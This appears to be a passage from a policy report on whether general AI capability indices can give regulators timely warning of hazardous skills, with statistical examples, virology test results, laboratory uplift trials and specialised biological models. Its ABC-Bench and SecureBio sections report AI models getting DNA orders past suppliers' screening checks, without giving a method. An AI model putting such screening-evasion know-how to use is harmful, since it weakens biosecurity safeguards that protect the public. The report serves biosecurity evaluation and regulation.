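Zhu then removed the linear effect of release date from every benchmark and repeated the analysis. This step followed Kearns (2026), *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, which removed the effect of model size from an older leaderboard and found that the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48. In Zhu's data the first factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, a drop of 14.9 points, just short of the 15-point pass mark Zhu had set. The uncertainty interval runs from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33, so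 release date may account for much of the general factor or very little of it. The effect of release date also includes real progress, since newer models are mostly better.

In the predictive test, Zhu hid the scores on one work benchmark and predicted them from the other eleven benchmarks. A plain average of the eleven explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and the three factors explained 81%. The difference in squared error was 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), which is small but unlikely to be chance. Using several factors gave clearly better predictions for three of the four work benchmarks individually, and better predictions for seven of the eight other benchmarks. The advantage holds for linear methods, which predicted best, but reverses for methods based on decision trees.

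The structural test finds one factor, while the predictive test shows that one index isn't enough. These results are compatible because the tests have very different thresholds. To count as a factor, a second dimension would have had to account for about 13% of all the variation (1.57 units out of 12), which is a high minimum for a table of 96 rows. The predictive test has no such minimum, so even a minor pattern will reduce the error a little if it recurs in models outside the fitting data.

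"One factor" in a study like this means only that no second dimension was big enough to detect; one may still exist. A skill that shows up in only one of twelve tests will hardly ever produce a factor of its own, however dangerous it is.

Zhu mentions a harder test that the study did not include: hiding all four work benchmarks at once. When only one is hidden, the other three can still help predict it. A regulator who uses a general score to screen for virology faces the harder case, with no virology results to work from. The 77% therefore probably overstates how well a general score could do there.

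### The tests that are missing

None of this evidence is about pathogens, hacking or persuasion. In its correlation study, Epoch AI sorted the benchmarks into maths, coding, reasoning and other. Zhu's twelve benchmarks cover academic knowledge, scientific coding, long documents, following instructions and paid work. Ho and colleagues say their collection of benchmarks probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* states that the general index draws on "almost no cybersecurity benchmarks".

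High agreement among ordinary tests is a reason to guess that hazardous tests will agree with them too. The guess is better for hacking, which overlaps heavily with programming, than for persuasion, which isn't obviously related to any of the four categories. It remains a guess until somebody compares results on the hazardous tests with the general index. The median of 0.68 can't replace that comparison, because it describes pairs of tests on which developers compete publicly, and they have no such incentive to score highly on tests of pathogen skills.

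Adding hazardous benchmarks to the general index would not fix this, because each field's weight depends on how many of its tests are included. One virology test among 41 benchmarks would hardly change any model's score. Twenty would change scores a lot, but the index would then be partly a biology index. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark in two would roughly double its weight without adding information. A separate index for each domain avoids the problem.

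### Fitting an index to one domain

Epoch AI derives its domain indices for mathematics and software engineering from its general index. It keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general fit, drops the benchmarks from other fields, and re-estimates each model's capability as the value that best explains its scores on the remaining benchmarks. A model needs results on at least two benchmarks in a field to get a score for that field.

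A model with a maths index of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well at mathematics as one would expect of a model with a general ECI of 160. This five-point gap is the residual, which is easier to picture as time. Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models gain 0.55 units a year on their original scale, or about 13 points on the present one, so a model with a five-point residual is four or five months ahead of its general level in mathematics.

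Small gaps may be noise, particularly when they rest on two or three benchmarks. If a model whose capability matches a benchmark's difficulty scores 55% by chance instead of 50%, its estimated capability rises by about 1 point if the benchmark is ARC-AGI and about 2.5 points if it is WeirdML, which has a shallow slope. Epoch AI publishes 90% intervals for this reason, and a gap within them is not evidence of specialisation.

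Anthropic's models provide a harmless example of a gap that seems to be real. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) finds that most generations of Claude have scored higher in software engineering than their general ECI would suggest, and the recent ones still do. They have scored lower in mathematics, although that gap may be closing, since Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 are both within one point of their general level. Ho and colleagues had seen the same pattern in single tests, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat its predicted score on a coding benchmark. Both analyses use Epoch AI's collection of scores, so the second isn't independent confirmation, but the pattern has lasted through several generations and fits what Anthropic is known to work on. A developer's priorities can evidently create a lasting gap between a model's performance in one domain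 and its general level.

"Underperforms" here means performs worse than other language models with the same level of general capability. Claude can underperform at mathematics in this sense and still be far better at it than most people. Likewise, a model with a negative gap in biology would be less capable there than its peers, but would not necessarily be safe.

Domain indices cannot show whether a hazard is growing faster than general ability, because Epoch AI rescales each one so that the two fixed models again get 130 and 150. Suppose that between those two models, capability rose by 2 units in mathematics and only 0.5 in virology, measured on the scale of the original fit. Rescaling multiplies the first gain by 10 and the second by 40, so both indices rise by 20 points. On a chart, the two subjects would appear to advance at the same pace, even though mathematics gained four times as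 much. A sudden jump would still be visible. If the next model gained another 0.5 units in virology, its index would rise from 150 to 170, and the chart would show that progress had sped up compared with the earlier period.

The rescaling also means that the two fixed models can never show a gap in any domain, however uneven their abilities are. This is awkward because Epoch AI's own essay places Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the most "Claude-y" models and GPT-5 among the least, meaning that the first is unusually strong at agentic tasks and the second is not. Every domain index uses the distance between these two models to set its scale.

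For hacking, Epoch AI had to depart from this procedure because the general collection contained almost no relevant benchmarks. It added 34 cybersecurity benchmarks, refitted the whole collection, and derived a Cyber ECI from the result. Some models, including an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, have a Cyber ECI but no general ECI because they have too few results on ordinary benchmarks. A regulator who used the public ECI as a screening trigger would have had no score for that early version.

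## How strong must a correlation be to give warning in time?

Suppose researchers tested every language model released since 2023 on virology and found that the results correlated with the ECI at 0.90. That figure would describe all the models together, many of them old and weak. A regulator has to decide about the few released this month, so the correlation alone would not justify using the ECI in place of the virology test.

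The same problem affects Epoch AI's correlations between benchmarks, which partly reflect the spread of release dates. METR's time horizons, for instance, cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, a short enough period that its ranking of models might well differ from those of other benchmarks.

### When everything improves at once

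Two abilities can correlate strongly just because both improve with time, a problem known as date confounding. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a quality-adjusted price index for AI services, found that general capability correlates with release date at 0.88 across 757 models. If virology scores also correlated with release date at 0.88, capability and virology scores would correlate at about 0.88 × 0.88 = 0.77, even if release date were the only thing linking them. The capability estimates behind the price index correlate with the ECI at 0.93, but the paper notes that almost any competent measure would pass that kind of check.

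A shared trend is useful for forecasting when models in general will reach some level, but it doesn't help distinguish between two models released in the same month. The general score can help with that only if it provides information beyond the release date.

Scores on ordinary benchmarks remain correlated after accounting for release date. Krakauer found that release date explained between 47% and 72% of the variation in scores on individual benchmarks. After subtracting a straight-line trend over time from each of five benchmarks, the average correlation between them was still 0.71. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) divided 53 models into those released before October 2024 and those released later, and its findings held in both groups. These results are reassuring, but neither analysis tested whether a general score predicts performance in a hazardous domain, and both groups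 still mixed strong models with weak ones.

### Why the frontier is different

A relationship that is obvious across models with a wide range of scores is harder to see among models with similar scores, an effect statisticians call range restriction. In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, ECI scores run from 54 to 162, but the 17 models listed for July and August have a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of only about 4 points.

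An invented example shows how much this matters. Across all models, general scores and virology scores each have a standard deviation of 12 and correlate at 0.90. Each extra point of general score then goes with 0.9 extra points in virology, on average. Individual models scatter around that line, and the standard deviation of the residuals is:

12 × √(1 − 0.90²) ≈ 5.23 points

Now take only the frontier models, whose general scores have a standard deviation of 4. Their general scores produce a spread of 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 points in virology, but the residuals are as large as before:

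virology spread at the frontier = √(3.6² + 5.23²) ≈ 6.35

correlation at the frontier = 3.6 / 6.35 ≈ 0.57

The general score accounts for 81% of the variation in virology scores across all models, but only 32% among frontier models. If scores follow a bell curve, the model with the higher general score also has the higher virology score in 86% of pairs drawn from all models and 69% of pairs drawn from frontier models.

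Real predictions are also less reliable at ordering models with similar scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, predicted missing benchmark scores from known ones for 84 models. Their predictions ordered 92% of model pairs correctly when the true scores were at least five points apart, but only 84% when closer pairs were included.

In the invented example, the relationship at the frontier is the same as everywhere else, only harder to see, but it can also be different. *BenchScope* (2026) compared a mathematics test, MATH, with a reasoning test, MuSR. Across models of widely different sizes, the two correlated at about +0.5, but among 111 models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, the correlation was −0.68. Larger models were generally better at both tests, but among models of similar size, those better at mathematics tended to be worse at MuSR. Range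 restriction alone can only move a correlation towards zero, so some other difference between these models must have reversed it.

### From correlation to warning time

Suppose the regulator in the invented example has chosen a virology score that counts as dangerous. The even-odds score is the general score at which a model has a 50% chance of having crossed that threshold. The chance is smaller at lower general scores, and the regulator wants to start testing models at the general score where the chance is 5%.

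On a bell curve, 5% of values lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the average, so the predicted virology score has to be 1.645 × 5.23 ≈ 8.6 points below the threshold. Each general point corresponds to 0.9 virology points, so the general score has to be 8.6 / 0.9 ≈ 9.6 points below the even-odds score. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has advanced 14 ECI points a year since September 2024. At that pace, it covers 9.6 points in about eight months.

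The same calculation for other correlations gives:

| Correlation across all models | Correlation at the frontier | Points from 5% to even odds | Time at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.31 | 20.1 | 17 months |
| 0.80 | 0.41 | 14.8 | 13 months |
| 0.90 | 0.57 | 9.6 | 8 months |
| 0.95 | 0.71 | 6.5 | 6 months |
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 2.8 | 2 months |

A longer time in the last column is worse because the regulator has to start testing earlier, when most models are still harmless. Whether a correlation is high enough depends on when the regulator starts testing. A correlation of 0.80 can give warning in time if the regulator starts more than a year ahead, but one of 0.95 can fail if the regulator waits until a hazard is as likely as not.

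The eight months can also shrink if progress speeds up, as it did when reasoning models arrived. Before then, the frontier rose by 6 points a year, and the same 9.6 points would have taken 19 months. A single release can also use up much of the margin. OpenAI's o1 raised the record by 6 points in about three months in 2024, which is almost two-thirds of the 9.6 points. The general score is also uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Opus 5 extends about 3 points either way, or two and a half months of progress.

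The 5% chance also applies to each model separately. If ten models reach that general score and their residuals are independent, the chance that at least one has crossed the threshold is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

Finally, giving warning requires an estimate of the even-odds score, and before any model has crossed the threshold, that estimate has to be extrapolated from weaker models. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) tested this kind of extrapolation on methods that estimate a model's full benchmark score from a tenth of the questions. When the methods learned from weaker models and predicted the scores of the strongest 30%, all but one did worse than a simple random baseline.

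### Where to set the trigger

Lowering the screening trigger catches more dangerous models but also wastes more tests. In the same invented example, suppose 100 models come out, 20 at each of five general scores: the even-odds score, and 5, 10, 15 and 20 points below it. On average, about 15 of the 100 have crossed the virology threshold.

| Trigger | Models tested | Dangerous models missed | Needless tests |
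|---|---|---|---|
| At the even-odds score | 20 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 5 points below | 40 | 1.0 | 26 |
| 10 points below | 60 | 0.1 | 45 |
| 15 points below | 80 | under 0.1 | 65 |

Each step down adds 20 tests but finds fewer dangerous models than the last. The first finds about four more, or one for every five tests. The second finds 0.85 more, or one for every 23 tests, and the third finds 0.1 more, or one for about every 200 tests.

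Whether it is worth running 23 tests to catch one dangerous model depends on the cost of an unnecessary test and the cost of missing a dangerous model. Suppose a full evaluation costs €200,000 and always gives the right answer. If a miss costs €1 million, testing is worthwhile whenever the chance that a model is dangerous exceeds 20%, so the trigger should be about 5 points below the even-odds score. If a miss costs €10 million, the break-even chance is 2% and the trigger should be about 12 points below, and at €100 million it should be about 17 points below. Making the harm a hundred times worse lowers the trigger by only 12 points because large residuals are very rare on a bell curve. For severe harms, the right trigger therefore depends mostly on how rare large residuals actually are, and past models provide the least evidence about that.

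### Models that don't follow the curve

The calculation treats each new model's residual as a random draw from the same distribution as past models' residuals. But developers don't choose their training data at random, and one who trains a model intensively on virology deliberately gives it a large residual. Suppose this adds 10 points to the model's virology score and leaves its general score unchanged. At the general score where an ordinary model has a 5% chance of having crossed the threshold, this model's chance is about 60%. Large residuals may already have occurred, as with Claude Mythos in hacking.

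Prediction errors on ordinary benchmarks also differ between developers. Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, used scores on a coding test to predict scores on a graduate-level science test for 34 models from ten companies. The two correlated at 0.72, but the 95% prediction interval was about 16 points either way. When Amin predicted one company's scores from a line fitted to the other companies' models, the average error was 6.5 points for OpenAI and 12.4 for Anthropic. Many of the scores are the companies' own, so some of that difference may come from how they ran the tests, but a regulator who fitted the same line to the same scores would have made the same errors.

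Saturated tests make the general score look more accurate than it is. Among Amin's models, the five best coders were within 1.3 points of each other on the coding test but 9.1 points apart on the science test. If a virology test saturates in the same way, the best models will all seem to have similar virology skills, and large residuals will disappear from the data where they matter most. According to a review that Zhu cites, nearly half of sixty benchmarks are saturated, and older ones are saturated more often. Saturation is less of a problem for general indices. *The Price of Intelligence* reports that its estimates were most precise at the frontier, contrary to its initial expectation, because the newest models take more tests. A hazardous domain with only one or two good tests doesn't have this advantage.

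### Small gains over many steps

A smooth rise in general ability can also produce a sudden rise in what a model can do. In Epoch AI's 2025 data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with an ECI of 130, scored 7% on OTIS Mock AIME, the competition maths test from the last section. GPT-5 mini at high effort, with an ECI of 144, scored 87%. The 14-point difference in ECI equals one year of progress at the frontier.

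Tasks with many steps can change even faster. Take a task with twenty steps, all of which have to succeed, and assume that the steps are independent and the model can't go back to fix a mistake:

0.90²⁰ ≈ 12%

0.98²⁰ ≈ 67%

When success on each step rises from 90% to 98%, success on the whole task rises more than fivefold. A benchmark that tests single steps would be almost saturated and would show a gain of only eight percentage points. If success on a step follows the ECI formula with ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21, that gain requires a rise of about 8 ECI points, which takes about seven months at the frontier's pace. A model that can notice and repair its mistakes would complete the whole task more often at both per-step success rates, so the increase would be smaller.

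The jump also matters less when an attacker can easily try again. An attacker who has a 12% chance of success on each of ten attempts will succeed at least once in about 72% of cases, so the danger was already there before the jump. Repeated attempts are more realistic for software than for laboratory work, where each failure uses up time and materials.

All-or-nothing scoring also makes early warning harder, and some researchers blame it for GPT-3's sudden jump in arithmetic. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) found that scores followed compute more closely when they measured the probability a model assigned to the right answer than when they recorded only whether it chose that answer. A study could therefore measure success on each step as well as on the whole task.

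### What a good study would report

A study that claims a general score can give warning of a hazard should report the correlation after controlling for release date. If general and virology scores each correlated with date at 0.88, a raw correlation of 0.90 between them would fall to (0.90 − 0.774) / (1 − 0.774), or about 0.56. Controlling for date also removes some real progress, so the study should give both the raw and adjusted figures. Zhu recommends comparing models from the same release window, which regulators also have to do.

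It should also report the error on models released after the ones used to fit the line. Zeng and Papailiopoulos did this for 27 models, predicting each one from earlier models and five of its own scores. The median error was 4.8 points, close to the 4.6 they got by hiding scores at random. That is encouraging, but half of the errors were larger, and five known scores provide more information than a single index. Such tests can also make predictions look better than they are. In one dataset used by *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026), predictions looked as good for newer models as for models held out at random, partly because the newer models had different scores as a group. Measured against the newer models' own average, the share of variation explained was about 31 percentage points lower than for the randomly held-out models.

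The most important result for a screening trigger is how many models had crossed the domain threshold while their general score was still below the trigger. A study should set both cut-offs in advance and report how long before each crossing the trigger would have gone off.

The trigger's miss rate is hard to measure when few models have crossed a dangerous threshold. If five have and the trigger caught all of them, the true miss rate could still be as high as 45% (at 95% confidence). Showing that it is below 5% would take 59 crossings without a miss. Researchers can get more crossings by setting lower virology thresholds that dozens of models have already passed, and checking how often the general score would have given warning of those. But they would then have to assume the trigger works as well at the dangerous level as at the harmless ones.

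## Do general scores track what language models can do in hazardous biology?

The virology scores in the last section were invented, but researchers have been testing real models on hazardous biology for several years. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) made one of the first direct comparisons between scores on such a test and general ability. They suspected that many safety tests mostly measure how capable a model is, which would let developers present gains in capability as gains in safety. The tests they checked included WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge mentioned in the first section.

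### The 2024 comparison

Ren and colleagues first calculated a general capabilities score for each of 26 chat models. They took the models' results on 12 ordinary benchmarks, including school maths, common-sense reasoning and medical exam questions, and rescaled them so that every benchmark had the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of the 12 results on which the models differed most. A model's capabilities score is its total on that combination, which accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results.

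They then calculated the rank correlation between the capabilities scores and the WMDP scores, and did the same with training compute for the 21 models whose compute they could find or estimate. The published figures are negative, which is easy to misread. Ren and colleagues wanted a high score on every test to mean a safer model, so they reversed WMDP, and a model that answers more of the hazardous questions correctly gets a lower score. The published correlation of −87.5% for biosecurity therefore means that more capable models knew more about dangerous biology. With the signs turned back round, the results are:

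| WMDP questions | Correlation with capabilities score | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 0.875 | 0.911 |
| Chemical security | 0.811 | 0.830 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.860 | 0.857 |

These correlations are high even compared with those for ordinary tests. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, had a correlation of only 0.777 with the same capabilities score.

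Compute seems to track hazardous biology capability slightly better than the capabilities score does, although it is causally further from the hazard. The difference could easily be due to chance, because the 95% intervals overlap. The capabilities score's correlation of 0.875, from 26 models, has an interval of about 0.74 to 0.94, and compute's correlation of 0.911, from 21 models, has an interval of about 0.79 to 0.96. All of these models also came out before reasoning training weakened the link between compute and ability.

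Release dates probably explain little of the correlation, because the models whose scores the paper lists came out within about a year of each other. Size matters more, since the models ranged from half a billion parameters to more than a hundred billion, and the smallest would do badly on almost any exam. If we cut the spread in general ability to a third, as in the last section's example of frontier models, a correlation of 0.875 falls to about 0.52.

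Ren and colleagues conclude that models' potential for weaponization increases significantly as they become more capable. Their data support the narrower claim that models with more general knowledge also have more knowledge of dangerous biology. One would expect this of models trained on much the same internet text, unless a developer deliberately removes the hazardous part. WMDP doesn't test whether a model can use that knowledge to help somebody whose experiment has failed.

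### Troubleshooting in virology

SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety designed the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) to measure that more practical kind of knowledge. It has 322 questions, many with images, about problems in virology laboratories. A model has to select every correct statement in a list, so guessing rarely works. The questions cover methods with both peaceful and harmful uses but leave out overtly hazardous material. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that the questions were meant to be practically relevant and impossible to look up online. A good VCT score is therefore better evidence than a good WMDP score that a model can give useful help, though the VCT is still a written test.

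The test is hard for people too. When the test came out in 2025, the post *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reported that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own sub-areas. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts on questions in their specialties.

Leading models have since outscored every expert who had taken the test. A pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% when SecureBio tested it in April 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to a limited group in June, scored about 54%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra may score higher.

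Progress on the VCT has nevertheless been slow compared with general progress. Between o3 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the best score rose by about 10 percentage points in 14 months. Over the same period, at 14 points a year, the frontier would have gained about 16 points on the ECI. We can put both figures into the ECI's formula to see how steeply VCT scores rise with general ability:

log-odds of 54% − log-odds of 43.8% = 0.16 − (−0.25) = 0.41

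slope = 0.41 / 16 ≈ 0.026 per ECI point

WeirdML, the flatter of the two benchmarks discussed earlier, has a slope of 0.08. If VCT scores had risen that steeply, GPT-5.6 Sol would have scored about 74%.

VCT scores used to rise faster. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, tested 27 models from the previous three years on eight biology benchmarks and found that the best score on the VCT's text-only questions had more than quadrupled. Models' virology skills may now be falling behind their general ability, or general progress may hardly affect the questions they still get wrong, perhaps because the answers are open to dispute. The scores alone are not enough to tell which. Either way, a regulator who expected VCT scores to keep rising at their earlier pace would have overestimated the newest models, which is a less serious error for a screening trigger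 than underestimating them.

### An index for biology

The VCT is a single test, but SecureBio also publishes a Bio Capabilities Index (BCI), which combines results from several biosecurity benchmarks using the same method as the ECI. The index appears on a public dashboard that covers more than three years of models from nine companies. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk about SecureBio's work, Cai used an earlier version of the dashboard to show scores rising across the biology tests.

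The most direct way to test whether general scores track what models can do in biology would be to compare the BCI with the ECI. As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published that comparison. A simple correlation wouldn't be enough, since both indices rise over time. The comparison would also have to account for refusals, because some newer models score lower on the BCI than older models in the same family only because they decline to answer risky questions.

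Models also rank differently on different biology tests. The pre-release version of GPT-5.5 had the highest VCT score that SecureBio had recorded. On World-Class Bio, which tests knowledge that only a handful of specialists have, it scored 53.2%, below its predecessors GPT-5.2 (56.2%) and GPT-5.4 (57.2%). These percentages exclude questions the models refused to answer, and the two older models refused about 16% of the questions, so the real order could be different. No general score could predict both results, because it would rank the models in the same order for both tests.

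Measurement noise makes it even harder to compare leading models. SecureBio later reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% on World-Class Bio, about nine points more than GPT-5.5. That puts GPT-5.5 at about 59%, six points above its pre-release version from April. The six-point difference may come from changes to the model or from different tools and settings in the test, and it is two-thirds as large as the gain from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol.

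### Will biology follow cyber?

In *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, SecureBio nevertheless argues that biology will repeat what happened in hacking, where warning signs built up for years until Claude Mythos made the danger obvious. The paper charts models' cyber and biological capabilities and urges governments to prepare before a model crosses a similar threshold in biology.

The chart is good evidence that biology scores will keep rising, but weak evidence for a sudden event like Mythos. Newer models tend to score higher on both sets of tests, which alone would make the scores correlate. Mythos caused alarm because its hacking ability had risen unusually fast, and a shared long-term trend doesn't predict sudden jumps. The argument would be stronger if each earlier jump in cyber ability had been followed by one in biology after a similar delay.

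Models' abilities in cybersecurity and biology may also develop differently. A computer can check an exploit within seconds, while checking a virology answer may take days of laboratory work, so developers can't train models on real results nearly as quickly in biology. They can still train on written questions, which would raise test scores faster than practical ability.

SecureBio accepts much of this. It says that the danger line was better defined in cyber than in biology, where harm also takes physical work. It therefore expects biological danger to emerge gradually as models give people more help, rather than at one clear point. This expectation fits the evidence better than the comparison with Mythos does. It also means that a fixed cut-off on a general index would not correspond to any particular event in biology. SecureBio's main recommendations, independent testing and controlled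 access, make sense even if no sudden jump comes, though SecureBio is an independent tester and so has an interest in recommending such testing.

### Where the recent gains are

An average score can hide where a model has improved. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, uses item response theory, the method behind the ECI, to examine the individual tasks inside biology benchmarks.

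A task is most informative about a model that has an even chance of getting it right. In the standard formula, the information a task provides is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of success. This is 0.25 at a 50% chance and about 0.02 at 98%, so one task at 50% provides as much information as about 13 at 98%. Ellison and colleagues found that many of the tasks no longer provide useful information about current models. A smaller group of difficult tasks still distinguishes between them, and the recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that are, in theory, relevant to real-world risks.

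Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions, and every recent model answers the 80 easiest correctly. One of them gets 4 of the other 20 right, and a newer one gets 12. The benchmark score rises only from 84% to 92%, but the newer model answers three times as many of the hard questions. If the hard questions are the ones that matter for harm, comparing the ECI with the overall score would greatly understate how much the hazard had grown.

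It is less certain that the tasks that are difficult for models are the ones that matter for risk. A task can be difficult for a model without being the step that stops an attacker. Tasks are classified as relevant to risk on the basis of theory, because nobody can observe how real attackers would fare with each one.

### Models that carry out the work

A question-and-answer test doesn't show whether a model can complete a piece of work. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) gave eight models software tools and asked them to do three jobs related to making DNA: designing fragments that can be joined together, getting a DNA order past the checks that suppliers use to catch dangerous sequences, and programming a laboratory robot. Biologists with a PhD or equivalent experience did the same jobs, with up to five hours for each.

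All the models that attempted a job did better on it than the median expert, but their lead varied a lot:

| Job | Experts' average | Weakest model | Strongest model | Weakest model's percentile among experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designing DNA fragments | 33% | 70% | 100% | 58th |
| Getting past supplier checks | 22% | 39% | 78% | 54th |
| Programming a robot | 20% | 51% | 100% | 90th |

On the first two jobs, more than 40% of experts did at least as well as the weakest model. Models did worst at getting past supplier checks, the only job without a published method to follow. Liu and colleagues conclude that models apply established methods very well but are weaker when a problem calls for a new idea. That conclusion rests on four models, because the other four refused all or nearly all attempts.

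The models' ranking doesn't closely follow their general ability. GPT-5.4, then one of OpenAI's newest models, scored 73% at programming the robot, the same as the open model Kimi K2.5, while Claude Opus 4, a much older model, scored 93%. But GPT-5.4's score has a standard error of 12 points, so its true rank could be higher. Liu and colleagues ran each task only ten times per model, which is enough to show that models beat most experts but not to rank models with similar scores.

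The models' lead over experts on ABC-Bench comes partly from being better programmers. They could do most of the work by writing code, while a biologist would normally design fragments by hand or with a dedicated tool. Some experts lost marks for programming mistakes even though they had at least two years' experience with the language. General indices also include a lot of coding, so ABC-Bench scores probably follow them fairly closely. A high correlation would therefore show little about the parts of biology that don't involve code.

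OpenAI's o4-mini-high also did the robot job in a real laboratory, writing the programs while a person ran them and passed back any error messages. It produced correctly assembled DNA in all three attempts, a better record than in the simulated test, where it did not always check its own work thoroughly. In this case, a low test score would have understated what the model could do with a person's help.

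A high score can also overstate the hazard. SecureBio tested a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI had not trained to refuse, and the model set a new record for getting past supplier checks. It did so by finding a known method that evaded one commercial screening program on most attempts. SecureBio judged that the method would be inconvenient for an attacker to carry out in practice.

### From the test to the bench

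These tests measure what a model can do, but most attackers would also need to do laboratory work themselves. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* describes marked improvement across biological benchmarks but says it remains unclear what this means for actual risk. To reduce that uncertainty, researchers have to give a model to some people, withhold it from others and compare how the two groups perform.

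In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with language models were about four times as accurate on computer-based tasks as novices without them. The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had an expert score. But the models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give. A model's own score therefore doesn't measure how much it helps a novice, even when both take the same written test.

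The laboratory trial mentioned in the first section, the largest public one of its kind, found a much smaller effect. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly gave 77 access to the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 access to the internet alone. The companies' filters for dangerous questions were off. Between June and August 2025, participants worked for 39 four-hour sessions, without instructors or written procedures, on five tasks that together represent making a harmless virus from its genetic sequence.

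The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks, which 4 of 77 did in the AI group (5.2%) and 5 of 76 did in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, which is compatible with anything from a large hindrance to more than doubling the success rate. Because so few people finished, the trial could have detected only a very large benefit. By a standard approximation, a trial of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the AI group's completion rate reached about 20%, three times that of the internet group.

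The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, which suggests a modest benefit. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. It was significant among participants who attended nearly all the sessions, but excluding the others can make the randomly assigned groups less comparable.

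Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI access makes a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, and the estimated probability that the effect is positive is 85.5%. They planned this analysis only after seeing that few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. The AI group also got further through the work. On 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people completed the step with AI than without it. Those steps are not independent, since anyone who completes a late step has usually completed the earlier ones.

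In spring 2025, o3 beat 94% of expert virologists at written troubleshooting on the VCT. But in a trial that summer, novices with models of the same generation were no more likely to finish the core tasks than participants without them. Part of the explanation is that the tasks require manual skill, which written advice can't fully replace. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. During the trial, the AI users became less convinced that the models were helping them, while the internet users became more convinced that a model would have helped.

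The models also made mistakes on the DNA task, often suggesting the wrong sequences and materials, though they gave users good step-by-step instructions for growing cells. Several newer models score above 90% at designing DNA fragments in ABC-Bench, but so does Claude Sonnet 4, which came out in May 2025, before the trial began. It scores 96% when it has coding tools and a precise description of what to produce. The trial's task was broader, but this result suggests that mid-2025 models could already do some of the work that novices failed to get out of them. Making the models easier to use might therefore increase uplift without any rise in their general scores.

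No larger laboratory trial with more recent models seems to have appeared as of October 2026. The earlier trial's modest result therefore can't be assumed to hold for today's models, and rising test scores don't show how much it would change. The trial also can't show whether uplift rises with general ability, because all the AI users had models from the same period. Testing that would require giving groups of participants models with clearly different ECI scores and comparing how far each group got. For now, regulators have almost no data for predicting laboratory uplift from the ECI.

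Trained biologists may be a more important group to study than novices. SecureBio's biologists judged that GPT-5.6 Sol gave experts meaningful help with tasks that have both peaceful and harmful uses, although it still needed the experts' judgement. Someone with the manual skills could benefit from a model's troubleshooting advice much sooner than a beginner would, but no public laboratory trial seems to have measured how much trained biologists gain.

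## Can general indicators flag specialised biological models?

Trained biologists also use AI models that can't read English. These specialised biological models learn mainly from DNA, proteins or other biological data. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, so a model can learn patterns in proteins much as a language model learns patterns in sentences. The inputs and outputs vary a lot:

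- AlphaFold takes a protein's sequence and predicts its three-dimensional shape.
- RFdiffusion takes a requirement, such as a molecule to bind to, and designs a protein structure that should meet it.
- ESM3 takes partial information about a protein's sequence, shape or function and fills in the rest.
- Evo 2, from the Arc Institute, takes a stretch of DNA and predicts the effect of a mutation, or writes new DNA on the scale of a million letters.

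Scientists use specialised biological models to develop medicines and vaccines. SecureBio warns that they could also help skilled people make biological weapons more dangerous than natural pathogens, whereas much of the concern about chatbots is that they might help beginners. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, researchers have used Evo models to design complete viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory. No published study has yet shown AI designing a new human pathogen that works.

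A general benchmark index can't score specialised biological models. Evo 2, for example, can't answer written questions, so it has no scores on the tests behind the ECI or on biology tests such as the VCT. If a regulator decided to test every model with an ECI above 140, it would have no ECI score for Evo 2, and a rule that treated models without a score as weak would exempt every model of this kind.

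### Far below the general thresholds

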